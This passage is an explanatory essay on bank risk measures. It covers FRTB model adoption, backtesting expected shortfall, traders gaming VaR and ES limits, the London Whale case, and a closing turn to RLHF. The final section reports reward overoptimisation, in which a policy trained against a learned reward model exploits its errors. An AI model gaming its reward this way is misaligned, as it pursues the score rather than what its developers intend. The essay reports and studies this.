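In 1996 banks asked to use their own models. The Commission now notes "very limited adoption worldwide" of such models under the new rules, and the PRA writes that a "surprisingly small number of firms" had been planning to use them. The PRA's *Cost benefit analysis* (2026) reports that only a few of the 13 firms with permission to use their own models under the current British rules are seeking it under the new ones. UBS and the Bank of Montreal, already subject to the new rules, both chose the standardised approach, as Wood reported in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (2026).

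Banks and their trade associations blame the design of the rules. They told the PRA that the models approach requires too much capital, produces unstable requirements and is hard to operate. They see the charge for non-modellable factors as a main obstacle, and they doubt that the attribution test can distinguish good models from bad ones. They would all benefit from lower requirements, so their complaints alone would be weak evidence.

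Supervisors have accepted part of the criticism, however. In data collected by the Basel Committee, non-modellable factors account for a material part of modelled capital. The PRA already expects banks to consider extra capital for risks that their VaR leaves out, and the new rules classify far more factors as non-modellable than the PRA's experience with those risks would suggest. The PRA concludes that the price count doesn't separate factors that trade rarely but can still be modelled from those that nobody can observe. The Commission describes a vicious circle in which outside firms could sell price data that would help more factors qualify, but have had little reason to develop it because so few banks use models.

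The PRA also gives reasons for the decline in internal model use that are unrelated to design mistakes. It expected some decline because the standardised approach is now better and the standards for models are higher. Some firms had previously used models to get lower capital requirements without necessarily modelling risk well. For a bank with less sophisticated systems, improving them may cost more than the capital it would save. On this view, some of the banks now giving up internal models had models that deserved less trust.

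Supervisors still don't want the largest trading banks to stop using their own models to set capital. If they did, the banks would still manage risk with those models, but a separate formula would set their capital. The PRA expects that they might then shift towards business for which the formula requires little capital, and that supervisors would have to rely more on their own judgement to find risks specific to each bank. An error in a common formula would also affect every bank that uses it.

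The EU's temporary relief measures have so far done little to encourage banks to use models, according to *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026). That may be because banks have little reason to build a costly system for concessions that expire in 2029. But risk managers expect even the planned permanent reforms to increase model use only slightly, on a limited number of desks, according to *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026). Badly calibrated charges for model doubt therefore seem to explain only part of banks' reluctance. Banks also have an adequate alternative that doesn't require them to prove their models are right.

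## Can a risk measure be estimated and checked against outcomes?

The new Basel rules set capital from expected shortfall (ES), but supervisors still test banks' models by counting value-at-risk (VaR) exceptions, the days when the loss exceeded the VaR forecast. The Basel Committee adopted this combination during a debate over whether anyone can check ES forecasts at all. A single day's result can't show whether an ES forecast was right, because ES is an average over bad days.

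### Scoring a forecast

People usually rank forecasters by average error, and the ranking depends on how the error is measured. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and three forecasters. The statistician knew the process and forecast the true mean each day, the optimist always forecast 5, and the pessimist always forecast 0.05. The statistician had by far the lowest average squared error. The pessimist had the lowest average absolute error, at 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97, and the optimist had the lowest average error relative to the forecast.

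The statistician's forecasts were sound. Forecasting the mean gives the best expected squared error, while forecasting the median gives the best expected absolute error, and in this case the median was less than half the mean. A score is therefore fair only if it matches the quantity that the forecaster was asked for. A quantity is elicitable if there is a score for which its true value has a better expected score than any other forecast.

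VaR is elicitable. If z is the forecast and a lower score is better, one suitable score is

$$S(z,L)=\begin{cases}(1-\alpha)(z-L) & \text{if } L\le z,\\ \alpha(L-z) & \text{if } L>z.\end{cases}$$

At the 95% level, the penalty is 0.05 for each unit the forecast is too high and 0.95 for each unit it is too low. Raising the forecast slightly therefore increases the penalty by 0.05 per unit on days when the loss is below the forecast and reduces it by 0.95 per unit on days when the loss is above. The two effects cancel when the loss is below the forecast on 95% of days, which makes the forecast equal to VaR.

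### Why ES has no score of its own

Suppose 20 is the best forecast for each of two positions under some score. If a coin toss decides which position a bank gets, 20 is still the best forecast, because any forecast's expected score is then the average of its expected scores for the two positions. An elicitable quantity that has the same value for two distributions must therefore have that value for any mixture of them.

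Gneiting showed that ES fails this condition. Here is his construction with numbers:

| Position | Possible losses | 95% ES |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 (95%), 10 (2.5%), 30 (2.5%) | 20 |
| B | 16 (95%), 20 (5%) | 20 |
| A or B, by coin toss | 0 (47.5%), 10 (1.25%), 16 (47.5%), 20 (2.5%), 30 (1.25%) | 21.5 |

In the mixture, some of B's ordinary losses of 16 displace A's losses of 10 from the worst 5%, which raises the average loss in that tail. No score can make honest ES forecasts optimal for A, B and the mixture.

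Gneiting wrote that the result "challenges the use of the CVaR functional as a predictive measure of risk". The journal version appeared in 2011, a year before the Basel Committee proposed ES. Paul Embrechts was one of the academics who had warned against VaR in 2001, but in 2013 he argued that ES could not be properly backtested and that the committee should keep VaR, according to Risk.net's *Mooted VAR substitute cannot be back-tested, says top quant*.

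### Scoring VaR and ES together

Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that a score does exist for VaR and ES as a pair, under mild conditions. Their result covers a whole family of scores. If v is the VaR forecast and e the ES forecast, one that works when ES is positive is

$$S(v,e,L)=\log e+\frac{1}{e}\Big(v+\frac{(L-v)^{+}}{1-\alpha}\Big).$$

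The bracketed term is the cost of a cash reserve v in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. Its expected value is lowest when v is VaR, and that minimum is ES. For any expected cost A, log e + A/e is lowest when e = A. The best forecasts are therefore the true VaR and the true ES.

A joint score can rank two models only if both forecast VaR as well as ES, and a poor score does not show whether the VaR or the ES forecast caused it. The user also has to choose a joint score from the family, and different choices can rank imperfect models differently.

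In *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015) propose using the score to compare a bank's model with a standard one. In their simulation, returns vary around a mean that changes every day. One model uses the day's mean, and a cruder one assumes the same, wider distribution every day. An ordinary backtest tends to pass the crude model because its exceptions occur at the right overall rate, but comparing scores shows that the other model is better. They suggest that a bank should have to show that its model beats the standard one, much as a drug company has to show that a new medicine works.

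### Testing one model

Acerbi and Szekely (2014), in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, reply that elicitability concerns "model selection and not model testing". A supervisor has to judge many banks with different portfolios, but scores are comparable only between forecasts of the same losses. Supervisors don't use VaR's score either. They count exceptions, which they can do because each day's loss either exceeds the VaR forecast or doesn't.

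Acerbi and Szekely propose three tests of their own. A severity test compares the average size of the losses beyond VaR with the ES forecast. A combined test also takes account of how many such losses occur:

$$Z=1-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{L_t\,\mathbf{1}\{L_t>\mathrm{VaR}_t\}}{T(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{ES}_t}.$$

The indicator 𝟏 is 1 on days when the loss exceeds VaR and 0 otherwise. Z averages zero if the forecasts are right and less than zero if they are too low. Suppose a bank forecasts a 97.5% ES of 10 million dollars every day for 250 days. It should expect 6.25 losses beyond VaR, totaling 62.5 million dollars. Acerbi and Szekely find that fixed thresholds of −0.7 and −1.8 suit a wide range of distributions, with false alarm rates of about 5% and 0.01%. Z would fall below these thresholds if the bank's losses beyond VaR totaled more than about 106 million and 175 million dollars, respectively.

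The combined test can miss errors that offset each other. Three losses averaging 20.8 million also add up to 62.5 million, so a bank with half the expected number of exceptions would pass if its losses on those days were twice the expected size. The severity test would detect this, but it doesn't count exceptions, so VaR has to be tested separately. The third test, a rank test, checks where each day's result falls in the model's whole forecast distribution, so the bank has to store that distribution.

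Acerbi and Szekely simulated how often each test, with a false alarm rate of about 4%, detects a bad model from 250 days of results. In these cases, the model assumes a nearly normal distribution.

| Error in the model | Severity test | Combined test | Rank test | Count of 99% VaR exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True losses 14% larger | – | 47% | 39% | 39% |
| True losses 34% larger | – | 97% | 94% | 94% |
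| Much heavier tails, same variance | – | 12% | 49% | 12% |
| Much heavier tails, same variance and 97.5% VaR | 70% | 20% | 60% | 21% |

These results show that expected shortfall (ES) can be backtested. Counting exceptions is no better than the ES tests at detecting larger losses, and it is poor at detecting heavier tails, the error that ES was supposed to guard against. But a year of data is too little for any of the tests to detect a 14% error reliably.

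### Tests that depend less on VaR

Bayer and Dimitriadis (2018) explain that most ES tests also need a VaR forecast, because ES has no counterpart to VaR's daily record of exceptions. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) offers one workaround, which is to count exceptions at several VaR levels at once, since the average of a few VaRs approximates ES.

In a later paper, Acerbi and Szekely constructed a test that is only slightly sensitive to errors in the VaR forecast. This is possible because the expected cost in the reserve formula is lowest at the true VaR and nearly flat around it, so a moderate error in VaR always raises the cost, but only slightly. For a normal loss with a mean of zero, a VaR forecast that is 10% too low raises the apparent ES by only about 2%. A bad VaR forecast can therefore make a bank's adequate ES forecast look too low, but it cannot hide an ES forecast that is too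 low.

Ordinary tests are also valid only if the supervisor fixes the number of days in advance. Someone who checks every day and stops at the first bad result will raise too many false alarms. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) analyses a method by Wang, Wang and Ziegel that avoids this by treating the test as a series of bets against the bank's forecasts. Suppose the 97.5% VaR is 8 and the ES is 10. For each unit staked, a bet pays 20 times the amount by which the loss exceeds 8. If the forecasts are right, the average payout equals the stake. A supervisor who stakes 1% of an imaginary fund each day loses that 1% when the bank's loss is 8 or less, and gains 79% when it is 12. If the forecasts are accurate, the fund has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its initial value, so the supervisor can reject the model as soon as that happens.

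*E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) extends the method to banks that report only ES and applies it to the NASDAQ share index. When the forecasts are too low, the fund grows more slowly than it would if VaR were known, so a bad model takes longer to detect.

### Expectiles

Another response to Gneiting's theorem is to choose a different risk measure. The τ-expectile of a loss is the number x that satisfies

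$$\tau\,E\big[(L-x)^{+}\big]=(1-\tau)\,E\big[(x-L)^{+}\big].$$

The expectile at level τ = 0.99 is the amount of capital at which the average unused capital is 99 times the average loss beyond the capital. The bond that loses 100 with probability 4% needs capital of 80.5 by this measure, close to its 95% ES of 80. Expectiles are elicitable, because forecasters minimize their expected score by reporting the expectile they believe in when the score is a squared error that weights forecasts that are too low more heavily than those that are too high. Expectiles are also coherent when τ is at least one half. Their scenario set contains every reweighting of P whose largest density is at most τ/(1 − τ) times its smallest.

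*Coherence and elicitability* (Ziegel, 2013) shows that expectiles are the only law-invariant risk measures that are both coherent and elicitable. The expected loss is the expectile at level τ = ½. Requiring all three properties therefore leaves only τ to choose.

Acerbi and Szekely object that expectiles can reduce the capital requirement for diversification even when there is none. Suppose a second bond loses 100 with probability 10% and always defaults when the first one does. Its 0.99-expectile is 91.7, so the requirements for the two bonds held separately total 172.2, but the requirement for holding them together is only 162.2. The 95% ES is 180 either way. Expectiles also depend on profits, so two banks with identical losses could face different requirements. Sherif (2014), in *End of the back-test quest?*, doubts that regulators would welcome this.

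### Robust against what?

In statistics, an estimate is robust if a small change in the data can change it only slightly. Rama Cont, Romain Deguest and Giacomo Scandolo found in 2010 that estimates of VaR are generally robust and those of ES are not, and they identified a conflict between robustness and subadditivity. In an earlier example, one extreme loss among 100 multiplied ES by eleven and left VaR unchanged. VaR's stability is an advantage if that loss is a typing error, but if the loss is real, it is the fault that led regulators to replace VaR.

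Steven Kou, Xianhua Peng and Chris Heyde also concluded that coherent risk measures are not robust. In *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014), Kou and Peng favour median shortfall, which is the median of the losses beyond VaR instead of their mean. They argue that robustness matters especially for a rule with legal force, because it should be consistently enforceable. Median shortfall is robust and elicitable, but only because it is VaR at a higher level. The 97.5% median shortfall is the 98.75% VaR, so it requires no capital for a bond with a 1% default probability, however large the loss.

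Volker Krätschmer, Alexander Schied and Henryk Zähle replied that the classical definition of robustness is unsuitable for risk measurement, because it treats two distributions as close even if their tails differ greatly. They proposed degrees of robustness instead of a yes-or-no property, and by their measure ES is less robust than VaR but still has some robustness. In *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013) recommend measuring changes in the distribution by the Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how far probability moves. VaR, ES and the mean are all continuous with respect to that distance.

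The ranking can reverse when the error is in the model rather than the data. *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5* (2014) considers eight risks whose individual distributions are known and heavy-tailed, but whose dependence on one another is unknown. The 99.9% VaR of the total can be anywhere from 31 to 465, and the ES from 178 to 498. Because the range is wider for VaR, a bank that trusts its data but is unsure how its risks depend on one another has more reason to worry about VaR than ES.

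### Six bad days a year

All these methods rely on very few observations. Hull and White (2014) note in *The shortfalls of expected shortfall* that a year of 250 trading days contains only about six losses in the worst 2.5%. They cite a 2002 study by Yasuhiro Yamai and Toshinao Yoshiba, which found that VaR and ES estimates at the same level are about equally accurate when losses are normally distributed, but ES estimates are less accurate when tails are heavy.

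The table shows the approximate standard error of each estimate, as a share of the true value, calculated from standard large-sample formulas for 250 independent daily losses.

| Distribution of losses | 97.5% VaR | 99% VaR | 97.5% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9% | 10% | 9% |
| Student's t, three degrees of freedom (very heavy tails) | 16% | 23% | 29% |

The Basel Committee's choice of a lower confidence level for expected shortfall (ES) removes its disadvantage in precision for normal losses but not for heavy-tailed ones. To estimate ES as precisely for heavy-tailed losses as for normal ones, a bank would need about eleven years of data, and markets may have changed in that time. Traders make estimation errors worse when they choose positions because the estimated risk of those positions is low.

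A bank can get more from a short sample by assuming a shape for the distribution and estimating only its parameters. Martin and Zhang find in *Nonparametric versus parametric expected shortfall* that the resulting ES estimates do not satisfy all the coherence axioms. If a bank assumes a normal distribution, its ES is the average loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation. This formula violates monotonicity, as the earlier lottery ticket example showed.

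### Academics and bankers

*An Academic Response to Basel 3.5*, whose first author was Embrechts, is more favorable to ES than his remarks the year before. It calls ES superior to VaR for adding up risks and for assessing how large a loss could be, provided that the average loss is finite. If the average loss is infinite, as it can be for some catastrophe insurance, ES is unusable but VaR still exists. The paper reaches no verdict on backtesting, and it warns that scarce data and model errors undermine both measures.

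Bankers worried more about whether the measure would work in practice. In *VAR replacement may be too volatile, banks warn* (Sourbes, 2014), Gary Dunn of Morgan Stanley repeated the claim that ES cannot be backtested and warned that its sensitivity to extreme values could make capital requirements too volatile. The simulations show that ES can be backtested, but the standard errors support his concern about volatility. Hull and White accept both difficulties, but agree with the Basel Committee that ES is better than VaR at discouraging bets with rare, disastrous losses.

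Even a perfect test of daily ES would not validate the figure that sets a bank's capital. That figure combines horizons of up to 120 days and estimates losses if a past period of stress returned. Acerbi told Sherif that he knew of no backtest, for VaR or ES, that could handle a mixture of horizons. Hull and White add that checking a stressed model would require a second period of stress, which banks don't have.

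## What happens when someone optimises against a risk measure?

A backtest treats a bank's portfolio as fixed. But traders know how the bank will measure their risk, and they look for the most profitable positions that stay within the limit. That search can defeat a limit even if the bank's probability model is correct. If the bank estimated the model from little data, the search also tends to find the model's mistakes. And when many firms obey similar limits, their trading changes the market that the model describes.

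### Leaving the worst states uninsured

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out the best strategy for a trader with a value-at-risk (VaR) limit, which requires the trader's wealth on a fixed date to be above a floor with at least a stated probability. Their trader dislikes risk, knows the true probabilities and can buy or sell a contract on any future state of the market (a "complete market").

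For example, a trader starts with 100 and wants to maximise the expected logarithm of final wealth. The market will turn out good, bad or disastrous, and contracts that pay 1 in those outcomes cost 0.70, 0.27 and 0.03 respectively. The table shows the trader's best choice of final wealth under three rules.

| Rule | Good (probability 80%) | Bad (19%) | Disastrous (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 114.3 | 70.4 | 33.3 |
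| Wealth of at least 90 with probability 99% | 106.8 | 90 | 31.2 |
| Shortfall below 90 worth at most 1 | 105.7 | 90 | 56.7 |

The second row caps the 99% VaR at 10. To meet this limit, the trader has to insure the bad state, but has no reason to insure the disaster, which is also the most expensive state to insure relative to its probability. The trader pays for the insurance by giving up money in the other two states, and so ends up poorer in a disaster than with no limit.

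Basak and Shapiro prove the general result that the trader insures against moderate losses but leaves the worst states uninsured, up to exactly the probability that the limit allows. In their numerical cases, losses in those states are 1% to 10% larger than those of a trader without a limit. The increase is modest, but it occurs in the states where a supervisor most wants smaller losses. If the market has fallen and wealth may end up on either side of the floor, the trader also holds more shares than one without a limit would, in the hope of getting back above the floor.

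They recommend limiting the expected size of losses instead. Their rule caps the present value of the shortfall below the floor. In the third row of the table, for example, the market price of insuring the whole remaining shortfall is 1. A trader under this rule is better off in the worst states than a trader without a limit, and never holds a larger share of wealth in risky assets than that trader does. In many realistic cases, losses in the worst states are two to ten times as large under the VaR limit as under this one.

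These results depend on how prices move. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* finds that when prices can jump, a trader with a VaR limit comes closer to insuring every state, which eases the problem.

### Why expected shortfall fails too

Expected shortfall (ES) takes account of the size of the worst losses, but an ES limit may not solve the problem if the trader bears little of those losses. Basak and Shapiro assume a trader who dislikes losses. A real trader, however, may share in the profits through a bonus and lose at most a job if the bank fails, and a bank's shareholders can lose only what they invested. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, study traders for whom doubling a very large loss makes it less than twice as bad. They prove that in many standard models of complete markets an ES limit has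 no effect on the highest expected utility such a trader can reach.

The proof uses a trade that nearly always makes a small profit and very rarely makes an enormous loss. Suppose a trader sells insurance against an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and buyers pay 0.5% of the amount insured. Selling 1 billion dollars of cover brings in 5 million. The event makes up 0.4% of the worst 2.5% of cases, so the average payout in those cases is 4 million, less than the premium. The 97.5% ES is therefore −1 million dollars. Selling 100 billion of cover lowers it to −100 million. An ES limit therefore never restricts how much cover the trader sells, and each additional sale leaves more room under the limit for other risks.

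This happens because the scenario set for a 97.5% ES contains only models that make an event at most 40 times as likely as the reference model does. The insurance is priced as if the event were 50 times as likely, so the premium exceeds the expected payout under every model in the set. A 99% ES has a cap of 100 and would catch this trade, but not one priced at 150 times the probability. In the Black–Scholes model, the standard model for pricing options, the ratio of price to probability has no upper limit, so such a trade exists at every confidence level.

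Armstrong and Brigo (2019), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, extend the argument to every coherent risk measure. They define a ρ-arbitrage as a position that costs nothing to enter, has a measured risk of zero or less, and has some chance of a profit. (An ordinary arbitrage, by contrast, can never lose money.) If L is the loss on a trader's existing portfolio and M the loss on a ρ-arbitrage, then for any size k

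$$\rho(L+kM)\;\le\;\rho(L)+k\,\rho(M)\;\le\;\rho(L).$$

Armstrong and Brigo show that when a trader ignores losses, a coherent risk limit fails to restrain them if and only if the market contains a ρ-arbitrage. Subadditivity and positive homogeneity let the trader add any amount of the ρ-arbitrage without using up the limit. Because VaR is never larger than ES at the same level, a VaR limit fails whenever an ES limit does.

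*Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures* (Herdegen and Khan, 2020) shows that in some markets, no portfolio is best for an investor who simply wants a high expected return and a low measured risk, because for every portfolio there is a larger one with a higher expected return and no more measured risk. It proves that ES avoids this problem only if some set of probabilities consistent with market prices stays strictly below the cap on reweighting. The largest possible loss is the only coherent measure that avoids the problem in every market without ordinary arbitrage, but it is too strict for most uses.

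### How likely is this in real markets?

If all returns are normally distributed, the problem rarely arises. The 97.5% ES of a normal position is 2.34 standard deviations minus the expected profit. It is negative only if the Sharpe ratio (the expected profit beyond what a safe investment earns, divided by the standard deviation) is more than 2.34. Few investments have a ratio that high. Herdegen and Khan calculate that in a market with a Sharpe ratio of 2.5, ES prevents the problem only if it averages less than about the worst 1.6% of cases, while the Basel rules use 2.5%. For a 99% ES the threshold is 2.67, and Armstrong and Brigo consider a Sharpe ratio that high unrealistic over a year or less.

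Options make the problem much more likely, because they let a trader sell protection against rare events. Armstrong and Brigo tested this with the prices of options on the S&P 500 share index on five days in February 2014, allowing for the gap between buying and selling prices. They used two probability models for the index, one based on past returns, with volatility that changes over time, and the other fitted to the option prices. Under both models, a ρ-arbitrage existed on all five days for a 99% ES, and also for levels well above 99.5%. The thresholds were unstable for the first model. Two runs of the same simulation for 11 February gave 0.29% and less than 0.01% as the smallest tail fraction at which ES fails.

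The theory also assumes that a trader can buy or sell any amount at the quoted price. In practice, trying to sell 100 billion dollars of insurance would push the price down and make buyers doubt that the seller could pay. Armstrong and Brigo concede that complete markets are an idealisation and that real trades would be very bad for the bank, not infinitely bad. Still, a risk limit does little to constrain a trader who stops only when the market runs out of buyers. UBS's mortgage tranches similarly produced small, steady income and rare large losses, and the bank accumulated 50 billion dollars of them.

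### Limits that do work

Armstrong and Brigo blame positive homogeneity, under which a trade with negative risk stays acceptable at any size. They recommend convex risk measures, but coherent measures are also convex, so convexity alone is not enough. *ρ-arbitrage and ρ-consistent pricing for star-shaped risk measures* (2022) identifies the property that matters as strong sensitivity to large losses, which requires any position that could lose money to become unacceptable at a large enough size.

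The entropic risk measure has this property. With θ = 0.05 and amounts in millions of dollars, selling $100 million of the insurance has a risk of −$0.2 million, so the trade is acceptable. Selling $1 billion has a risk of $811 million, which makes the trade unacceptable. Ruling out such large trades is a stronger reason to give up positive homogeneity than the difficulty of selling large holdings, which a bank can account for when it values them. But ten desks could each sell $100 million of the insurance and stay within their own limits, so the bank has to apply the measure to the total.

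A limit on expected utility also works. For example, the bank might cap the expected squared loss, counting gains as zero. Selling 100 times as much insurance then uses up 10,000 times as much of the limit. Armstrong and Brigo prove that in a market with finitely many assets, a limit of this type fails only if there is an ordinary arbitrage. The penalty can be less steep than a square, as long as it grows more than proportionally to the loss.

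Banks could also keep ES and check it more often. The results so far concern a limit on the final outcome, whereas banks usually check their limits at least daily. In *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020), the bank checks continuously, each time assuming that the trader will keep the current holdings for a fixed period. If the trader can hold only a share and cash, the limit caps how much the trader can invest in the share. Suppose the share has an expected return of 15% a year and a volatility of 25%, and the interest rate is zero. A $1 million limit on the ten-day 97.5% ES then caps the holding at about $9 million.

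This cap prevents the extreme strategies, because copying a bet on a rare event by trading shares can require a huge holding just before the bet is settled. Whether the cap exists depends on the confidence level and the period. With a ten-day period, the share's Sharpe ratio would have to reach about 11.7 before the cap disappeared, but with a one-year period 2.34 would be enough. The size of the limit doesn't affect whether the cap exists, but it does determine how much harm the trader can do. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a cautious manager would prefer no trading once the limit exceeds about 130% of the starting capital.

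Frequent checks fail again if the trader can trade options. The trader chooses an option position that comfortably meets the ES limit. If the market moves and the position nears the limit, the trader replaces it with another that meets the limit. The bank sees an acceptable ES at every check while the possible loss grows. Armstrong and colleagues suggest limits on expected utility or stress tests for such traders.

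### Exploiting errors in the data

So far the bank has known the true probabilities. When it estimates them from past returns, an optimiser can find risk-free profits that do not exist. Suppose share A did better than share B on every day in the sample. An investor who bought A and shorted B (sold borrowed shares of it) would have made money every day. The estimated ES of this position is negative and becomes more negative as the position grows, so an optimiser that minimises ES will make the position as large as it can.

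Such patterns easily arise by chance. If two shares are equally good, the probability that one beats the other on all ten days is 1 in 512. Among 100 equally good shares there are 4,950 pairs, so on average nearly ten pairs will show this pattern. Combinations of three or more shares create many more chances for such patterns to appear. A policy trained against a reward model can exploit the reward model's errors in a similar way.

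*Noise sensitivity of portfolio selection under various risk measures* reports that minimising ES in simulations sometimes had no solution, even when there were few assets relative to the number of days, and calls this "a completely unexpected phenomenon". In *On the Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, Ciliberti, Kondor and Mézard analysed large portfolios with methods from statistical physics. They found a phase transition, an abrupt change that occurs when the data series becomes too short for the number of assets. Past that point, the best portfolio is infinitely long in some assets and infinitely short in others.

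The threshold is easiest to calculate at the highest confidence levels, where ES becomes the largest loss in the sample. Suppose that daily returns are independent and symmetric around zero, so that no portfolio has a higher expected return than another. For N assets and T days, the chance that some combination of long and short positions never lost money in the sample equals the chance of at most N − 2 heads in T − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With 100 days, this chance is about 1% for 40 assets, 42% for 50 and 96% for 60. With 1,000 days, it is close to zero for 400 assets and close to one for 600. The threshold is therefore about one asset for every two days.

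At lower confidence levels, the problem starts at this number of assets or fewer, because ES never exceeds the largest loss. With a year of 250 daily returns, an investor who minimises ES can expect to find no solution with more than about 125 assets, and many funds hold more than that.

Even when a solution exists, it can be unreliable. In a 2011 paper, Andrew Lim, George Shanthikumar and Gah-Yi Vahn simulated investors who chose portfolios by minimising ES, and called the measure "coherent but fragile". Optimisation magnified the estimation errors, and heavier tails made them larger still. The standard error of ES for a fixed portfolio therefore understates the error for a portfolio chosen for its low estimated ES.

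### Penalties and position limits

A common remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large positions to the quantity being minimised. If the estimated ES of the trade in A and B is −g per unit, and the penalty for k units is ck², the best size is g/(2c) units instead of infinity. *Optimizing Expected Shortfall under an ℓ1 constraint* (2021) studies a limit on the total size of all positions, counting long and short positions alike. A ban on short selling is a special case, since all positions must then be positive and add up to the money available.

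Some penalties also follow from a worst case over models. Suppose an investor minimises the worst 97.5% ES over a Wasserstein ball, the set of distributions reachable by moving the data an average distance of at most δ. The worst model moves only the worst 2.5% of cases, so it can move them by an average of 40δ. If distance is the largest change in any one asset's return, this adds 40δ times the sum of the sizes of all positions to the ES. If A beat B by exactly 0.1% every day, the estimated ES of buying A and shorting B in equal amounts is −0.1% of the amount held on each side. A δ of 0.002% adds 0.16%, which raises the ES to 0.06%, so the trade no longer looks riskless.

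But this penalty grows only in proportion to the position. If A had beaten B by 0.3% every day, the trade would still have negative risk and the investor would still want an unlimited amount of it. A squared penalty or a fixed cap prevents this whatever the data are. But the investor has to choose the penalty or the cap, and when data are scarce, that choice can affect the final portfolio more than the data do.

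### Limits that change the market

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once authorities use them for control. Jón Daníelsson, who had helped write the 2001 warning about Basel II, applied Goodhart's law to finance in 2002, arguing that a risk model breaks down when regulators use it to set rules. The data behind the model come from a time when traders were not all reacting to it.

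Daníelsson, Hyun Song Shin and Jean-Pierre Zigrand built models of how this happens. Suppose a group of banks owns 100 billion dollars of shares with a total VaR of 5 billion, the most their limits allow. Bad news raises estimated volatility by a quarter, so VaR rises to 6.25 billion and the banks have to sell 20 billion of shares. The sales push prices down and raise estimated volatility again. If it rises by another 10%, the banks have to sell about 7 billion more, before counting losses on their remaining shares. One bank could sell without much effect on prices, but the banks all have to sell at once. The three economists call this endogenous risk, because it comes from the reactions of people in the market rather than from outside news.

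An ES limit would cause the same sales, since ES also rises with estimated volatility. The Basel requirement to calculate ES for a past year of stress should weaken the effect, because a sudden rise in current volatility changes that ES much less.

Models differ on how VaR limits affect prices. Basak and Shapiro also model a whole market in which only some investors have a VaR limit, and find that the limit raises volatility when the market is falling and lowers it when the market is rising. The cause is almost the opposite of forced selling, because the limited investors want more shares when they are close to the floor, and volatility has to rise to offset this demand. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, use a similar model and find that VaR limits tend to reduce volatility, though in some cases they make extreme losses more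 likely. The direction of the effect therefore depends on whether a limit forces investors to sell as soon as risk rises or leaves them free to gamble until a fixed date.

### The London Whale

In 2012 the Chief Investment Office of JPMorgan Chase, the bank that had popularised VaR, lost at least 6.2 billion dollars on credit derivatives. These are contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. The office invested the bank's spare deposits, and its positions were so large that other traders nicknamed the London trader behind them the "London Whale". The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on the case in March 2013.

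In January 2012 the unit exceeded its own VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit for four days. Senior managers temporarily raised the bank's limit. At the end of the month the unit switched to a new VaR model, which a specialist on the trading side had developed, and its reported VaR fell from 132 million dollars to 66 million. The positions were no safer, but the breach was over and the traders had room to add to them. The face value of the portfolio grew from 51 billion dollars at the start of the year to 157 billion by the end of March.

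The bank's inquiry found that the new model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the estimated volatility. In April the bank reported that the unit's average VaR for the first quarter was $67 million. In May it returned to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million.

This is mainly a case of gaming the measure, but more crudely than in Basak and Shapiro's model, where the trader adjusts the portfolio to suit a given measure. JPMorgan's unit kept its portfolio and changed the measure instead. Endogenous risk made the loss worse, because the positions had become too large to sell without moving prices, which VaR took as given. Replacing VaR with ES would not have helped against the faulty formula, since halving every estimated loss halves any coherent risk measure, by positive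 homogeneity. The unit also breached its various risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, but managers largely disregarded these warnings.

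## How does a risk measure become a training objective for an AI system?

A training procedure, like a trader under a risk limit, searches for whatever scores well on a given measure. For language models, that measure is often a learned model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then adjust the policy (the language model) so that its answers score higher on the reward model. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the reward model saves money because people no longer have to judge every answer.

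Most reward models assume that only the difference between two scores matters:

$$P(y\text{ beats }y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}.$$

If y scores 1 point higher than y′, people choose y 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, they choose it 95% of the time. Adding the same number to both scores doesn't change these percentages.

RLHF can be very effective. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite a 2022 study in which people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times larger that had no comparable training. But a reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, and training then optimizes for its scores as if they were the goal.

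In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when an AI system is trained against a learned reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes their set-up, in which a large "gold" reward model replaced human judges and a smaller one was trained to imitate it. As training against the smaller model went on, its scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose, peaked and then fell, an effect called reward overoptimisation. Wang and colleagues point out that training itself makes the problem worse, because it changes the system's answers until they are unlike those the reward model was trained on.

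### Data, environment or reward

A designer who wants to use a risk measure here must first decide what is uncertain. With rewards, larger is better, so the worst case is a minimum, and one adds the penalty for an implausible model instead of subtracting it. The three main options are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{data:}\quad &\max_\pi\min_Q\{E_{x\sim Q,\,y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]+\alpha(Q)\},\\
\text{environment:}\quad &\max_\pi\min_p\{E_{p,\pi}[r_1+r_2+\cdots]+\alpha(p)\},\\
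\text{reward:}\quad &\max_\pi\min_{r'}\{E_{\pi}[r'(x,y)]+\alpha(r')\}.
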